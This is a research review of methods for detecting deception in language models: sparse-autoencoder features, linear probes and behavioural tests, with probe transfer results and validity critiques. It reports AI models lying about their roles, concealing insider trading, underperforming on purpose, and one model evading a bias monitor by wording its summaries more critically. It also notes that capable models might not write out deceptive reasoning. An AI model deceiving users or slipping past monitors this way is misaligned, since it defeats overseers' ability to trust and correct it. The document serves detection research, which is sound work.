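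Feature-based methods often start from a sparse autoencoder, and researchers label its features by the inputs that activate them most. A feature labelled "deception" is therefore one that responds to text that seems deceptive or is about deception. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, from a website that applies standards from other sciences to interpretability, points out that the usual evidence for such a label, that the feature responds to deceptive text, is circular because the label was based on those same responses. A better test is whether the feature stays inactive on sarcasm, fiction and hypothetical questions, but researchers seldom run it.

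An actor playing a liar is following an instruction to deceive, and a detective novel is full of deception, but neither the actor nor the novelist is trying to fool anyone. A probe trained on instructions might respond to the actor, a deception feature might respond to the novel, and a behavioural test that looks for false statements would count both.

### When a false answer isn't a lie

Behavioural tests supply the labels by which researchers judge the other methods, so errors in those labels affect everything else. Smith and colleagues discuss three sources of error:

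- **Reflex.** An opossum that plays dead deceives predators without needing any idea of what they believe. A dog that whines at the door may have learned only that whining gets it into the garden. If it goes on whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, that suggests habit. One language model learned to summarise loan applications in training that rewarded bias towards certain nationalities and penalised any mention of nationality. It got past the monitor by describing disfavoured applicants more critically. Its outputs don't show whether it was planning to conceal something or had only acquired a habit.
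- **Role-play.** In one MASK scenario, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret service agent and assured the President that some documents were safe. Its reply included stage directions about its posture and its racing pulse, so it may have taken the prompt as an invitation to write fiction. When told it could stop role-playing, it nearly always dropped roles like this one.
- **Changed belief.** When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it kept saying so and was hard to talk out of it. If the prompt changed what the model believed about itself, it was mistaken rather than lying.

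The researchers also asked Gemma 3 a multiple-choice question about viruses. The user claimed that a correct answer would help to make a bioweapon and a wrong one would prevent it. Gemma often gave a wrong letter, followed by an explanation that the error was meant to disrupt the user's plan. A test that recorded only the letter would count this as deception, even though the explanation disclosed the intent.

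Such cases are hard to settle because we are often unsure of a model's goals as well as its beliefs. Smith and colleagues suggest that models which use tools may be easier to study, because their actions can contradict their statements.

### Whether the methods agree about one model

In *The Secret Agenda*, all 38 models lied at least once about their faction, though the study is preliminary and the number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30. When DeLeeuw and colleagues examined a Gemma model's features during such lies, those labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were mostly inactive. Of the features they expected to activate, only one, for secrecy in interactions, did so reliably.

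They also tried to stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying about its role by turning deception-related features down, and then up. They tried more than 100 features, but the model kept lying. The tool itself seemed to work, because turning down a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning them.

The labels may be wrong. A bluff in a party game may also have little in common, inside the model, with the texts about betrayal that gave the features their names, or the model may have used other features when one was suppressed. The experiment doesn't distinguish these possibilities, but it does show that a feature's label and a false answer in this game are poor evidence for each other.

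DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success using unlabelled features to compare prompts that led a model to make an insider trade with prompts that led it to refuse. The two groups separated clearly. However, the features that differed most concerned securities regulation, financial transactions, code for executing trades and quantities in structured data. These could show that the model is placing a trade, which it can do without deceiving anybody.

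Probes often agree much better with behavioural labels, but sometimes for the wrong reason. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) told Gemma 3 models to give false answers to factual questions and trained probes to distinguish these cases from honest ones. Kumar scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random deceptive case above a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

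The best probes scored at least 0.998. But in 29 to 41 per cent of the supposedly deceptive cases, the model gave the correct answer despite the instruction to lie. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the probe scored 1.000 on cases where the model gave a false answer and 0.998 on those where it didn't. The probe therefore detects something that the instruction produces, whether or not the model lies. Kumar notes that this could be an intention to deceive, but that the probe could also be responding to the prompt itself.

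The probe hardly distinguishes lying from being told to lie, though these are different properties. Campbell and Fiske's test should expose this sort of failure, which the overall AUROC alone would not reveal.

Natarajan and colleagues provide another part of such a table. They trained 16 probes using instructions for different types of deception, such as evasion, forgery, bluffing and white lies, and compared their scores on the same responses. The probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies correlated at about 0.85 on average. A second group, which included bluffing, concealment and overt lies, averaged 0.53, and the probe for counterfeiting didn't fit into any group. Probes for jokes, ignorance, harmless role-play and other controls formed their own group, which is some evidence that the deception probes don't just detect unusual instructions.

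The meaning of the high correlations is less certain. Evasion and forgery might involve one internal state, or the six probes might all be detecting some feature of the instructions. Comparing the probes with a second method would help to decide. Natarajan and colleagues favour intention as the explanation, partly because the choice of instruction explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in probe performance, while the choice of training facts explained 2.5 per cent. But this is weak evidence about intention, because a probe trained to tell two instructions apart will depend on what those instructions are.

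*Mechanistic Validity* presents a Campbell and Fiske table for sparse-autoencoder features, with question marks in nearly every cell. It fills in only the comparison between autoencoders trained from different random starting points, which share relatively few features. Features can still be useful as inputs to a probe. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found that probes did about as well on sparse features as on ordinary activations. Both kinds of probe learned from the same labels, so their similar performance doesn't validate those labels.

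A more complete study could score one model's responses for deception, role-play and the presence of an instruction to lie, and include cases where some of these are present without the others. The example of the dog at the door suggests a behavioural measure. Experimenters could tell the model that its listener already knows the truth. A model that was trying to create a false belief then has less reason to lie, whereas one that was lying out of habit or as part of a performance may continue. Experimenters could also check whether the probe's readings drop in the same cases as the lying does, and whether an intervention along the probe's direction changes lies more than it changes fiction.

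### Carrying over to other lies

If deception were a local kind, a probe trained on some lies should work on others. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues got encouraging early results with a probe trained on simple cases in which a model was told to be dishonest. Natarajan and colleagues report that the probe scored above 0.96 at detecting concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance on tests.

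Later studies found much less consistency. Kumar trained probes on three kinds of deception and tested each probe on all three. These are the AUROC scores for the largest Gemma 3 model:

| Training data | Tested on false factual answers | Tested on deceptive role-play | Tested on statements that contradict beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False factual answers | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Deceptive role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
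| Statements that contradict beliefs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Every probe was nearly perfect on its own kind of deception, but only one did noticeably better than guessing on another kind. The probe that scored 0.15 did much worse than guessing because it usually rated honest statements as more deceptive than dishonest ones. Reversing its ratings would give 0.85. It had detected a feature that separates honest from dishonest cases in both datasets, but in opposite directions, so the feature can't be deception itself. Kumar also tried using different layers, but that didn't help.

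Moustafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in Mistral Small 3.1. An ordinary linear probe scored 0.76 at one layer and 0.84 at a deeper one when the model had been told to convince a user of something false about itself. When the model falsely denied having dangerous knowledge, the same kind of probe scored 0.14 and 0.13. A probe trained on that second dataset, using activations from a follow-up question about whether the model had just been deceptive, scored 0.94 and 0.95. The activations therefore differed between the denials and honest answers, but not in the way the first probe had learned.

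In the study by Natarajan and colleagues, a probe with a generic instruction averaged 0.689 across ten datasets, and the best single alternative did only slightly better, at 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. That figure overstates the benefit of specialisation, because the researchers chose the probes after seeing the results. Some of the specialisation is real, though, because the probe that did best on one half of a dataset also did best on the other half 45 per cent of the time, against about 6 per cent by chance.

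Their results also depend on the model. The generic probe used the same instructions as Goldowsky-Dill's, but it scored only 0.518 at detecting deliberate underperformance in Gemma 2 9B. In one example, a prompt told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. The model answered a question about faulty software truthfully, but the generic probe flagged the answer as deceptive. A probe trained on overt lies did not.

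Some of these failures come from narrow training. Kumar's probes for the largest model fell to about chance when the model wrote in styles they hadn't been trained on, such as pirate talk or poetry. After training on four styles, they averaged 0.983 on four others. But the styles were different ways of wording the same sort of lie, and Kumar didn't show that training on several styles helps probes generalize from one sort of lie to another.

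*Rift* (2026) reports the best evidence for a common property. Its probes transferred between families of language models, with scores from 0.87 to 0.98 and an average of 0.933. A probe trained on English lies also scored 1.000 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. These results count against the idea that every model represents lies in its own way. They are compatible with the failures in the other studies if a given sort of lie has a similar internal signature in many models but different sorts have different signatures. That would make some sorts of lie local kinds without making deception as a whole a kind. *Rift* also claims that its probe works when researchers elicit lies in different ways. That would be harder to reconcile with Kumar's table, but *Rift* describes the result across languages as the best controlled.

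Most of this evidence concerns deception that a prompt asks for or strongly encourages. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) trained probes on both spontaneous and instructed lies and tested how well they transferred between the two. It also tested steering and found that success at detecting deception and success at controlling it don't always go together. Smith and colleagues stress that without trustworthy examples of strategic deception, nobody can check whether a detector works on it, even if the detector does work.

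### Claims to detect "unsafe cognition"

The word "unsafe" groups internal states by their consequences for us, much as "poisonous" groups substances by their effects. Carbon monoxide stops blood from carrying enough oxygen, while strychnine causes convulsions by acting on nerve cells. No single chemical test detects every poison, so toxicologists test for particular substances. Similarly, a developer who trains one probe on examples of deception, harmful planning and other worrying behaviour may not get a general detector of unsafe cognition.

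Whether a state is unsafe can also depend on facts outside the network. A network may use the same knowledge of how viruses evade the immune system to help a vaccine researcher and to help an attacker. A probe that detects this knowledge can't distinguish the two cases unless the network also represents who is asking and why.

Unsafe states may still have something in common. In 2025, Smith and colleagues observed that models mostly had to write out their reasoning to carry out complicated deceptive plans, so a monitor could look for that reasoning in many different cases. They warned that more capable models might not need to write it out. Many harmful plans might also involve a representation of what an overseer would object to. Researchers could test this hypothesis by checking whether the representation appears in new kinds of harmful plan and is absent when a model keeps a harmless secret,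 such as a surprise party.

Natarajan and colleagues recommend that organisations decide which kinds of deception worry them most and use probes matched to those. This is sensible, but it leaves out dangers that nobody has anticipated, and using more probes produces more false alarms. If each of ten independent probes wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless responses, together they will flag 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10 per cent. Developers who use several probes should report which behaviour each was tested on, in which models, and how often it flags harmless role-play. Low readings from all ten would be evidence that those behaviours are absent, but little evidence that the model is safe in other respects.
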